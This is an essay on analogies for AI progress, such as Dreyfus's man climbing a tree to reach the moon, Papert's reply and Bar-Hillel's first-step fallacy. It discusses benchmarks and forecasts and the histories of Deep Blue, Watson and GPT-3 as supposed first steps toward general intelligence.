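# Analogies for Narrow and General Progress in AI: Trees, Mountains and Moons

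## Narrow AI, general AI and how an argument by analogy works

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly at many tasks, and people disagree about whether this improvement is bringing it closer to the general intelligence that humans have. Many of them compare AI progress to a climb, and two such climbs illustrate the disagreement. A man who climbs a tree to reach the moon gets nearer with each branch, but a 20-metre tree covers about one nineteen-millionth of the distance, and at the top he has nothing that will take him further. A woman who climbs a mountain to reach its summit has less left to climb with every metre she gains, and if her slope leads to the top, she gets there by carrying on.

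Sceptics who compare AI with the tree, an image best known from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, mean that improving the present kind of program does not bring us closer to general intelligence, while people who compare it with the mountain mean that it does. The two camps can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the results show progress towards general intelligence.

### The basic terms

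A system is narrow AI if it performs well on one task, or a small family of tasks, but can't do others unless someone rebuilds it. The blogger Scott Alexander (2021), in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, gives the extreme example of a formula that decides parole cases from facts such as the seriousness of the crime and the offender's age. Asking the formula to play chess makes no sense, so it would be wrong to call it bad at chess. According to Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, a practical sign of narrowness is that a person usually has to reprogram or reconfigure the system if the context or the task changes a little.

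General intelligence is the ability to do, or quickly learn to do, a wide range of tasks, usually judged against the range humans can do. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing for it by asking a machine to make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen, a test cited by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. A machine with general intelligence is called an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 for a book that Goertzel was editing.

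Many systems fall between the parole formula and the coffee-maker. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality from 0 (no ability at any task) to 5 (the full range of human cognitive tasks). They put AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, at 1, because it could not use its skill even in closely related games. Waymo's self-driving car gets a 2, and the chatbots ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since superseded, get a 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, which is a much lower bar than AGI. The old two-way division fits the parole formula well, but it fits a modern chatbot badly because a chatbot is plainly not narrow in the old sense, yet that alone does not make it an AGI.

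A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. One example is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which tests reading comprehension. By 2021, the best programs had passed the human score on it, and headlines announced that computers were overtaking people at reading (Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). Mitchell objects that the test covered only a very limited version of reading, and that programs could exploit statistical shortcuts in the questions. François Chollet, who designs tests of machine reasoning, had made a more general complaint in 2019. He argued that a benchmark score measures skill, and that a developer with enough training data can increase a system's skill without giving it any general ability to reason (summarised in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, 2026).

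Transfer, which means using what a system learned on one task to do better on another, would answer that complaint. In 2021 DeepMind trained agents on many games in a simulated three-dimensional world. The agents then played hide-and-seek and capture-the-flag with decent strategies on their first attempt, though they had not been trained on either game. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, is a less clear example. It mastered Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, but it learned each from scratch. Its learning method was fairly general, but its skill at one game did not carry over to the others.

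Scaling means improving a model by making it larger and training it with more data and computing power, while keeping the method largely the same. Deep neural networks, layered programs loosely inspired by the brain, owe much of their rise to scaling. Mitchell notes that they had existed since the 1970s but took over the field only after about 2010, when researchers had huge datasets from the web and fast parallel chips. Better training methods also helped.

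A ceiling is the level beyond which a given method cannot improve, however much effort is added. For example, the basic single-layer perceptron, a simple learning machine from the 1950s, cannot learn to tell whether exactly one of two switches is on, no matter how many examples it gets. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical account of such limits in 1969. Networks with more layers are fairly close relatives of the perceptron, but they solve the switch problem easily, so the ceiling was specific to the single-layer design.

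### The form of the argument

An argument by analogy reasons from a familiar case, the source, to a less familiar one, the target:

1. The source has feature A and feature B.
2. The target has feature A.
3. So the target probably has feature B, or something like it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from 1785. The philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets resemble the Earth: they orbit the sun, take their light from it and turn on an axis, and several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" that they too have inhabitants. His premises were true but, as is normal in an argument by analogy, they give the conclusion some support without guaranteeing it.

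With the tree as source and AI as target, the argument looks like this.

| | The tree | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Effort takes the climber higher | Effort takes programs to higher scores |
| Similarity | Each metre leaves him nearer the moon | Each gain leaves programs nearer to human performance on the task tested |
| Difference | Anyone can see where the tree stops | The limits of a method are seldom visible in advance |
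| Inference | No amount of climbing reaches the moon | So, probably, no amount of this work reaches general intelligence |

However, the mountain also has both of the listed similarities. Effort takes the woman higher, and each metre brings her closer to her goal. If we put the mountain in the first column, the same premises lead to the opposite conclusion, that more of this work will probably reach general intelligence. The tree and the mountain share Feature A, so we cannot use it to decide which of them AI resembles.

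The two climbs differ in what makes one fail and the other succeed. The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished similarities between source and target, which she called horizontal relations, from connections within each, which she called vertical relations. In the source, the man fails because the tree ends and because climbing is no use in empty space. Calling AI a tree therefore only restates the sceptic's conclusion unless the sceptic names something in AI that plays the same part, such as a limit on the current method or an ability that the method cannot supply.

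The argument still has some value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which a conclusion can be "plausible". In the first, the conclusion has some degree of probability. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes it somewhat more likely. In the second, the idea only deserves investigation. The tree analogy meets this more modest standard well, since it gives a good reason to ask whether a run of successes leads anywhere. But it gives only weak support for thinking its conclusion probable as long as the mountain analogy fits the same facts.

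### Four questions for any picture

Other writers have replaced the tree with towers, rising water, aircraft and ladders. Four questions bring out what each version commits its user to.

1. What stands for height?
2. What stands for the goal?
3. Does a continuous path join the climber's position to the goal?
4. Could the climber tell, from where he stands?

The meaning of height depends on the analogy. In the tree analogy, height represents overall closeness to human intelligence. *Mt. intelligence* (Piekniewski, 2017) instead uses height to represent performance at a task and each point on the ground to represent a different task, so the width of a hill represents breadth. In that landscape, a program that beats everyone at one game is high up but covers almost no ground.

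Even a measure built for the purpose involves choices. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten components and adds up the scores, giving each component a weight of 10%. On this scale OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. The 30-point gain came from seven of the components. Scores for speed and the retrieval of stored knowledge did not change, and both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to go on learning new things and keep them. GPT-5 was therefore more than halfway to AGI by its total score, but had made no progress by its weakest component. Burnell and colleagues, who use a different set of ten faculties, prefer not to combine the results. Their profile shows where a system ranks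 among a sample of adults on each faculty. They expect a system that falls below the human median on even one faculty to struggle with at least some real-world work.

Whether a climb counts as progress depends on the goal. *The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mocks the idea that climbing Everest is a useful first step towards reaching the moon. Climbing the mountain is useless in this analogy only because the goal is the moon instead of the summit.

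AI researchers have not agreed on their goal. Goldfeder and colleagues, among them the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, deny that human intelligence is general. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, who is widely considered the best human chess player in history but loses easily to an ordinary computer. They say people call him good at chess only by comparison with other people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have replied that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough, and that with finite amounts people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They seem right about that, but it is a weaker objection to the usual standard, human breadth, than they suppose. Human breadth may deserve a humbler name than "general", but it is still a definite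 goal that people already meet, whereas nothing could master every possible task.

The dispute is usually mainly about whether a continuous path leads from narrow AI to general intelligence. The continuum claim holds that one does, so any improvement in narrow AI is also progress toward general intelligence. Mitchell lists it first among the fallacies behind overconfident forecasts. Alexander defended a version of it in 2021. He expected learning programs to widen by stages, from Go to all board games, then to video games, to skills such as writing and art, and eventually to whole careers. One of his readers objected that this puts all progress "on some sort of line that ends in AGI", which is the point in dispute. Alexander replied that human brains look like much larger rat brains, so enlarging a basic learning system may be most of what it takes, though he allowed that motivation and attention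 might need real breakthroughs. Graded scales such as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's cannot show whether a continuous path exists, because things can be ranked without a path connecting them, as a tree, a hill and the moon can be ranked by height.

The man in the tree can see both the top branch and the moon, but AI researchers can rarely see both the limit of their method and their goal so clearly. Researchers needed a mathematical analysis to establish what the perceptron could not learn. A benchmark works like an altimeter, measuring the height reached so far but not the ground above. Its score can also overstate a system's general ability if the test questions were in the training data, which is why Burnell and colleagues want test sets that developers never see.

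### Direction and pace

Claims about direction (whether the present path leads to the goal) are distinct from claims about pace (how soon anyone will arrive). An analogy that supports one kind of claim may have no bearing on the other.

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the moon. He is certain that nobody will get there on winged aircraft, which is a claim about direction. He also expects human-level intelligence to stay out of reach for a very long time, though he admits that he does not know how long. The analogy does not support this second claim. Brooks points out that two hundred years ago nobody could have argued convincingly either way about whether chemical rockets would reach the moon, and that kind of ignorance is as compatible with a short wait as with a long one.

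Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, disputes the inference that AGI is far away if current methods are on the wrong path. He assumes for the sake of argument that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can never become AGI, and that a new method as important as they were is necessary. To estimate when that method will arrive, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a given number of years will probably last about as many again. His figures fit a simple formula: if *a* years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting more than another *t* years for the next is *a*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer, the network design underlying these models, dates from 2017, so *a* is nine. That gives a 50% chance of a successor within nine years and a 25% chance within three. If the new method has to be as deep a change as modern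 deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the formula gives a 50% chance within sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five.

Alexander offers the calculation as little more than a bound. A single gap between discoveries is weak evidence about the next one, and the estimate depends on which past discovery the new one has to match. His list dates neural networks to the 1950s. If AGI needed a break as fundamental as that, the same formula would put the even-odds date about seventy years away, though he thinks this unlikely because the brain is itself a neural network. A new method would also need time to mature. The transformer took five years to yield ChatGPT, but he argues that most of that time was spent building up computing power that laboratories now have. These doubts don't undermine his main point, which is that a man who finds himself in a tree can climb down, and how long he then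 needs depends on what else is available.

The mountain analogy has the opposite gap. Even if the path is right, the walker's speed so far doesn't determine when she will arrive, because that also depends on the height of the summit and the ground in between. A straight line through the two scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published would reach 100% in 2028 or 2029. That projection assumes that the last points come as easily as the first, including the ten for long-term memory storage, where two years of rapid progress had added nothing.

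## The man in the tree and the moon: Dreyfus in 1965 and Papert's reply

In 1963 the computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman published *Computers and Thought*, an anthology of early work on AI. They defined progress in the field as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus (1965) answered in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that, by this definition, anyone who climbs a tree could claim to have made progress towards flying to the moon.

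Dreyfus wrote the paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. A footnote to the tree analogy gives an example of the claims he objected to. One program of the time could answer questions about baseball if the user kept to a very small vocabulary and a few kinds of sentence. The anthology describes it as an important first step towards explaining how people understand language. Dreyfus thought this description absurd.

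Feigenbaum and Feldman pictured intelligence as a continuum, with existing programs near the low end and the milestone of human intelligence further up. Nobody had proved that an insurmountable hurdle lay in between, so they saw no reason to think researchers would never get there. Dreyfus rewrote their passage as a speech by a fifteenth-century alchemist, who admits that his work on base metals is at an early stage but points out that nobody has proved the philosopher's stone impossible. The parody answers their argument well, because the lack of a proof that no path exists is not evidence that one does. But Dreyfus needed other evidence to show that AI resembles alchemy.

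Dreyfus thought progress in AI was slowing, and he considered two explanations. One was that researchers were moving along a continuum like velocity, where more money and time would bring further progress, but each gain would take more than the last. Accelerating an object from 90% to 99% of the speed of light, for example, takes nearly four times as much energy as accelerating it from rest to 90%, but the object still goes faster. The other was that researchers faced a discontinuity, like the man in the tree, in which case they should abandon their current approach.

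Dreyfus compared AI research to a man climbing a tree to reach the moon, but he did not think the moon was out of reach. He advised the man to come down and start working on fire and the wheel. He noted that people did eventually make gold from lead, once they had given up alchemy and reached the level of the atomic nucleus. He also accepted that the brain is a device that produces intelligence, but he claimed that the digital computer, the only kind of machine then available, could not produce it.

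### Early success and later stagnation

Dreyfus began with a contrast between what AI researchers had promised and what they had delivered. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, forecast that within ten years:

1. a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out;
2. a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
3. a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
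4. most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about programs.

Simon also forecast general intelligence when he said that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind.

By December 1965, eight of the ten years had passed. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had beaten a former Connecticut champion, but chess programs had done much worse. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos played poor but legal chess on a six-by-six board. Nine years later, according to Dreyfus, the only improvement was that programs now played badly on a full-sized board. The program that Simon wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960.

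In problem solving, the same three men had written the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. Their later General Problem Solver could work out how to get three missionaries and three cannibals across a river without the cannibals eating anyone. By the end of 1962, however, Newell was admitting that most of the problems of organising such programs remained at least partly unsolved. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, had written in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not doing so by 1963.

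Translation had the earliest success but also the clearest failure. A mechanical dictionary was working by 1954, and five government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research over the next ten years. Researchers mainly learned how complicated grammar and meaning are. Their programs could replace words one by one but couldn't use context to choose between a word's senses. In pattern recognition, programs could transcribe hand-sent Morse code and learn to recognise hand-printed letters, but a programmer usually had to tell them which features to look for.

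This record was a good reason to distrust Simon's dates, but it is weaker evidence for the tree analogy. Pattern recognition does not fit the story of early success and later stagnation, since Dreyfus himself says it had no simple early successes. Failed forecasts are also better evidence about the forecasters' judgment than about what machines can do. A reviewer of his later book in The New York Review of Books similarly complained that the old boasts mattered less and less for judging AI's prospects. A slowdown would also look much the same in both of Dreyfus's analogies, because progress slows on the approach to the speed of light too. To choose between them, he needed to explain why the climbing had to stop.

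### What digital computers were supposed to lack

He looked for the reason in how people think. Simon and Newell had recorded a chess player thinking aloud, who first noticed that one of his opponent's rooks was undefended and then worked through the moves that might exploit it. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through "counting out". Programs could only count out, and in chess the possible continuations multiply too fast for that. A person can zero in, he argued, because information from all over the board influences what he notices without his having to examine it piece by piece. Dreyfus called this fringe consciousness.

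People can also tell what is essential in a problem from what is not. Simon's group had written a planning program for logic problems that seemed to do this too. It had twelve operations for transforming a formula and planned with only the essential ones. But the programmers had picked out the eight essential operations themselves before the program ran, so Dreyfus concluded that the insight was theirs.

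The third ability Dreyfus described was tolerance of ambiguity. The best example came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and a pioneer of machine translation. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Any reader knows that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work this out. A program would need to know the usual sizes of pens and boxes, and countless other facts that might matter in the next sentence. He thought it was hopeless to try to give a computer a universal encyclopedia.

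Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activity into four areas.

| Area | Examples | Prospects on a digital computer |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Learning nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Good |
| Simple-formal | Noughts and crosses, checkers, theorems in decidable parts of mathematics | Good |
| Complex-formal | Chess, Go, theorems in undecidable parts of mathematics | Slight |
| Non-formal | Riddles, translation of natural language, recognition of varied and distorted patterns | None |

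Chess and Go have exact rules, so a computer could in principle calculate everything. Dreyfus thought they were beyond digital programs because in practice there was far too much to calculate, and a program could reduce the work only with human abilities that it lacked. AI had succeeded in the associationistic and simple-formal areas, and he thought researchers expected that success to spread because they wrongly assumed that all four areas lay on one continuum. Significant developments in the other two, he argued, would have to wait for a completely different sort of computer, whose only existing prototype was the brain. He concluded that "the boundary is near" and that continued optimism bordered on self-delusion.

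Dreyfus identified what corresponds to the treetop in AI, which the tree analogy alone leaves out. He argued that digital computers cannot zero in, pick out what is essential or tolerate ambiguity. He also named tasks that he thought this inability put out of reach, so his claim could be tested.

### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, where Dreyfus taught philosophy, wrote a long and very rude reply. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) separates three claims: that digital computers have some limit in principle, that AI research is stagnating, and that the limit is not far beyond what programs can already do. He thought a limit in principle was of little interest until someone said where it was. Computers can't draw a round square, for example, but neither can people. He thought Dreyfus had used the supposed stagnation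 to locate the limit, so he spent much of the reply attacking the claim that research was stagnating.

Dreyfus had never said how to measure progress, or how much of it would prove him wrong. Most of the experiments he cited came from an anthology of early papers, and he wrote about chess as if nothing had happened since the ten-year-old's victory in 1960. Papert thought the early chess programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of bugs, in which case their defeats revealed little about computers. Dreyfus had also contrasted the slow development of machines for reading print with the rapid progress of the moon project, and Papert replied that it had about 10,000 times the research budget.

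Papert was most persuasive about numbers. Dreyfus wrote as if computers either could or couldn't play chess, whereas Papert said that some could play it to some degree. The difference between chess and checkers was also one of degree. Papert took 30 as a plausible average for the number of legal moves in a chess position and 7 for checkers. A program that looks *n* moves ahead then has to consider 30ⁿ sequences in chess and 7ⁿ in checkers. For six moves that means 729 million sequences against about 118,000, so a computer some 6,200 times as fast could search chess as deeply as the slower one searched checkers. The gap widens with depth, to about two million times at ten moves, but better machines and cleverer programs can still reduce it.

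Dreyfus had missed this partly because he overestimated what checkers programs did. He wrote that one could explore all the possibilities in checkers as many as twenty moves ahead. With seven choices at each move, there would be about 80 million billion sequences, which would take a machine checking a million a second roughly 2,500 years. Samuel's program evidently played well without examining every sequence, so the same might be possible in chess.

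Papert also asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed where existing ones had failed. Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from their first decade, and Papert wrote that his theory took account of no number between "twenty" and "enormous". This objection has held up very well. Papert thought that a machine able to see and use simple tools might need more knowledge than one programmer could give an IBM 7094, a large computer of the early 1960s. A single modern AI chip performs billions of times as many operations per second as that machine.

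Some of Dreyfus's arguments did not depend on stagnation. He argued, for example, that a computer could not use context to interpret a sentence, because each word's meaning depends on the others and the computer would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert answered that the same reasoning would make it impossible to solve the equations *x* + *y* = 101 and *x* − *y* = 99, since *x* depends on *y* and *y* on *x*. Anyone who has learned algebra can solve them together to get *x* = 100 and *y* = 1. The example shows that mutual dependence does not by itself make a problem unsolvable, though it doesn't show how to program a computer to understand English.

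The best-known part of the dispute is a game of chess. Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play MacHack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and the program won easily. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with no comment except a line from Dreyfus's paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the state of the field, not making a prediction. That is a fair defence of the sentence, but Papert had a good answer. If MacHack was a significant development, Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary had already failed once. If it was not, a "near" boundary could still be beyond the level of most human players.

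In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) admitted the defeat and described himself as "a rank amateur". He wrote that MacHack had since lost all its tournament games in the past two years and seemed to have "reached a point of saturation", just as one would expect given the limitations of digital computers. He was again treating a pause in progress as a limit, five years after Simon's deadline for a computer world champion had passed.

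Papert compared AI's supposed stagnation to the history of aviation. The pioneers of aviation built whole aeroplanes and flew them. By the 1960s the people solving the problems of supersonic airliners were specialists, such as metallurgists and mathematicians, who could not have built an aeroplane by themselves. An outsider who judged each of them by how well he could fly would conclude that aviation had come to a halt. Papert argued that AI was going through the same change and that Dreyfus mistook its growing maturity for stagnation. Papert also compared Greenblatt's program to the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk, which lasted only twelve seconds. Spectators couldn't see the Wrights' great contribution, which was to build an aircraft that the pilot could control instead of one that was stable by itself. Spectators of Greenblatt's program likewise couldn't see that he had designed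 it so that programmers could easily understand and change it.

The aviation analogy is a good reason not to infer a dead end from a lack of spectacular results, but it is no better than the tree as evidence of where AI was heading. A field on the wrong path can also divide its work among specialists and improve its tools, and Papert knew only in hindsight that aviation had succeeded.

Papert thought that intelligence comes from a great deal of knowledge and from operations on that knowledge, so an intelligent system would have to be large. He therefore saw money and the supply of talented people as the main barriers. He contrasted his view with those of two kinds of extremist, the followers of Dreyfus, who thought the project impossible, and romantics, who expected intelligence to emerge from machines that were randomly connected or organised themselves. Papert was right that size mattered,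 but the romantics were closer than he was to the method that eventually worked. Modern neural networks start with random connection strengths and gain most of their knowledge as training adjusts those strengths, not from people writing it in by hand.

Papert's reply also does not refute the tree analogy. He wrote that anyone could see steady progress by watching machines perform, but performance improves in the analogy too. Dreyfus had made the analogy easier to attack than necessary by tying it to the claim that progress had stopped.

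### Bar-Hillel and the fallacy of the first step

The error that the tree illustrates is now usually called the first-step fallacy, which people credit to Bar-Hillel. He described it in machine translation in a 1960 report that Dreyfus quotes. In their first year, researchers solved many problems and came to feel that a working system was close. They did not realise that these were the simplest problems and that the "few" left were very hard.

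Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) gives his general version, which is that the step from not doing something at all to doing it badly is usually much shorter than the step from doing it badly to doing it well. People who see a computer do something badly for the first time tend to assume that doing it well is only a matter of time.

Bar-Hillel was due to explain the fallacy at a conference in October 1967. His example was a chess program that plays its first six or seven moves well but may still play the rest of the game badly. The day before his talk, Papert told the same audience that Greenblatt's program was as good as a talented player with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel gave his talk anyway, but added that he seemed to have been wrong. Later he went to MIT to play the program. At first it replied within about a second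 and played by the book. On the tenth move he deliberately chose a move that no expert would have recommended. The program took about a minute and a half to reply, and blundered so badly that he was clearly going to win.

The game illustrates his point well, because the good opening moves came from stored chess knowledge and showed little about how the program would play without it. But it was one game against one program, and later programs overcame the weakness.

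Papert and Bar-Hillel also exchanged analogies at the conference. Papert said that new teachers should spend three months in a circus, because a trainer whose lions fail to learn a trick can blame only himself. Bar-Hillel answered with a trainer who tries to teach his lions chess, then conversation, and finally dies spending a night in their cage. The two men disagreed about whether the pupil was able to learn, and each man's story assumes his own answer.

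Bar-Hillel's fallacy and Dreyfus's tree differ slightly. Bar-Hillel warned that the remaining distance may be much greater than it looks, which could be true even if the path is continuous. His warning fits the approach to the speed of light at least as well as it fits the tree. Dreyfus claimed that there was no path from existing programs to human intelligence. Forecasters who accept Bar-Hillel's warning should predict a later date, but if they accept Dreyfus's claim, they should expect the present method never to reach human intelligence.

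Later versions changed the image further. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared AI researchers' claims of progress to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was getting closer to landing on the moon, a remark that Mitchell quoted in 2021. This version is funnier than the original but loses half of its point, because a monkey can't come down and invent the wheel. By 2012 Hubert Dreyfus was arguing that climbing a hill gives no assurance of reaching the sky by carrying on, because the climber may have overlooked a serious problem ahead. In 1965 he had said that the boundary was near. The hill analogy supports only the more cautious claim that early success doesn't guarantee eventual success, which is much easier to defend.

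### Where the boundary turned out to be

Simon's chess forecast came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. In 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. Both programs ran on digital computers, so Dreyfus had been wrong about where the boundary of what such computers could do lay.

Dreyfus described what the games require better than he forecast what computers would do. He had listed "global intuition and detailed counting out" for chess and Go, and AlphaGo roughly combines the two. A neural network that has learned from millions of positions suggests promising moves, and a search works through their consequences. Dreyfus was wrong to think that a digital computer could do only the counting out. In 1965 he quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who wondered whether pattern recognition and translation might need a computer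 that worked naturally with patterns and vague similarities. Neural networks come fairly close to that description, and ordinary digital machines can run them. Dreyfus accepted in 1972 that a digital machine can simulate an analogue one if a precise mathematical function relates the analogue machine's output to its input.

Computers have also made progress in the non-formal area, where Dreyfus had seen no prospects at all. Chatbots now translate between natural languages, solve riddles and identify which kind of pen a toy box fits into. Dreyfus did say that people usually learn such skills from examples and use them without consulting rules, and he was right that programmers would not succeed by writing the rules down. In the edition titled *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) described his book as "a view of a bygone period of history", because most people had stopped expecting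 general intelligence from hand-written rules and facts. The systems that succeeded learned from examples, but on the kind of computer he had ruled out.

Simon's other forecasts had mixed results. The mathematical results of 2026 indisputably fulfilled the one about theorems, almost sixty years after its deadline. Critics disagree about whether computers have written music of considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology still do not take the form of programs. Simon later promised that machines would be able to do any work a man can do by 1985, and Marvin Minsky, who headed MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. American Heritage (2024) sets these promises beside Minsky's admission in 1982 that AI was among the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

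On chess, then, Simon was right that a digital computer would become champion, but badly wrong about how long it would take. Dreyfus correctly expected it to take much longer than ten years, but he was wrong to think that digital computers could not do it.

The surviving part of his argument is that early success alone does not show that a path continues. Chess and translation are a good test of this because they looked very similar in 1965. Both had started quickly and then disappointed the people who worked on them, and Dreyfus gave the same diagnosis for each. The path continued in chess. Deep Blue looked ahead through possible moves and scored the positions it reached, as the programs of the 1950s had, but it was far faster and its scoring was much better. The early path in translation mostly ended. Today's systems learn from huge collections of text and owe very little to the mechanical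 dictionaries and hand-written grammars of that period. The tree was a fairly good picture of early machine translation and a bad one of early computer chess, but nobody could have known this from the early successes or the slowdown that followed.

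## Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3: three systems called first steps

People kept describing new programs as first steps long after Dreyfus mocked the habit. Mitchell collected three examples in 2021. Admirers hailed Deep Blue as "the first step of an AI revolution". IBM described Watson, its computer that won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as "a first step into cognitive systems". GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was called a "step toward general intelligence".

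Mitchell thinks that all three descriptions rest on the continuum claim, which lets people infer progress towards general AI from any single success. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises a talk in which she argued that a chess computer's intelligence may differ greatly from the kind people use in everyday life, so an advance in one may not help with the other. In her view, common sense was the obstacle that researchers kept running into.

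She objects to the inference, but its conclusion could still be true. In 2021 she left open whether bigger networks and more data would give AI real understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing. The later history of the three systems is better evidence on this question than what people said about them at the time.

### Tests named after abilities

Names make the inference easier. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who called the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested they call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince themselves that it understood anything. Mitchell found the same habit at IBM, which said on its website that Watson understood "context and nuance in seven languages". She also found it in the names of benchmarks such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation, which tested far less than its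 name suggested. When programs beat human scores on such tests, the humans were typically online workers doing small paid tasks.

In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao found a clear case of the statistical shortcuts that she warned about. Google's language model BERT scored 77% on a test of picking the unstated assumption behind an argument, only three points below untrained people. It relied largely on cues such as the word "not", which appeared more often in correct options. Niven and Kao added a reversed version of each question, so that the cues appeared equally often in right and wrong options, and BERT's score fell to about the level of guessing.

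Shortcuts are a good reason to distrust a benchmark score, but they don't show that AI systems can't acquire the ability the benchmark was meant to measure. Chatbots can now answer questions about almost any document a user gives them, which is much closer to the abilities those benchmarks were named after.

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997. It had 480 chips built for chess and could examine about 200 million positions a second. For each position at the end of a line of moves, it added up points for features such as a safe king or a rook on an open file. It then chose the move that led to the best position it could reach if its opponent also played well. The chips could recognise about 8,000 features, and IBM's engineers and their grandmaster advisers set many of the point values by hand.

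IBM hoped to use Deep Blue's design, in which many processors share one calculation, to simulate molecules, analyse financial risk and search large databases. Parallel computing did become important in all those areas, but Deep Blue's chess skill could not be applied there because it consisted of chess features, their point values and chips wired to generate chess moves. IBM retired the machine after the match, and its two cabinets went to museums in Washington and California.

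Later programs such as Stockfish took the same approach much further and became far stronger than any human, but only at chess. As a step towards general intelligence, Deep Blue is one of the clearest examples of a tree in AI. One part of its approach was useful elsewhere, since AlphaGo and its successors also search ahead through possible moves, though in a different way.

### Watson

Watson was broader than Deep Blue, because *Jeopardy!* clues can be about anything. It answered them in stages:

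1. It analysed the clue's grammar to work out what kind of thing the clue asked for.
2. It searched about 200 million stored pages for possible answers, often finding hundreds.
3. More than a hundred scoring methods rated each candidate, for example by checking whether its dates fitted.
4. A formula, tuned on old clues with known answers, combined the ratings into a level of confidence.
5. If the confidence was high enough, Watson pressed the buzzer.

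Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter, two of the greatest Jeopardy! champions. Its best-known mistake was on a clue in the category "U.S. Cities", about a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. The correct answer was Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto. Watson had learned from old clues that a category's name is only a weak guide to the answer, so it gave little weight to "U.S. Cities", which any human contestant would have treated as decisive.

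IBM then promised to transform medicine. Mitchell quotes a top IBM executive saying that Watson could read all the world's health-care texts "in seconds". The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project to advise on cancer treatment, and shelved it before doctors had used it on patients. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson health business to an investment firm.

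The quiz had suited Watson's method unusually well. Nearly every clue has one short, undisputed answer, and IBM's researchers found about 95% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. By contrast, a cancer patient's notes are full of abbreviations and contradictions, and two good doctors may recommend different treatments. IBM's engineers also had thousands of old clues with answers to tune the system on, but no comparable stock of cancer cases with a known best treatment. In 2023 IBM reused the name for watsonx, a set of products built around large language models rather than Watson's original method.

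### The Go program and the method that learned Go

One reply to Mitchell, which Alexander makes in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, is that a narrow program can come from a much less narrow method. To make a Go program, a developer starts with a program that is good at learning and has it play itself an enormous number of times. The resulting program can only play Go. Alexander thinks people who say an "algorithm" could never become intelligent are usually looking at the result and forgetting the learning method that produced it.

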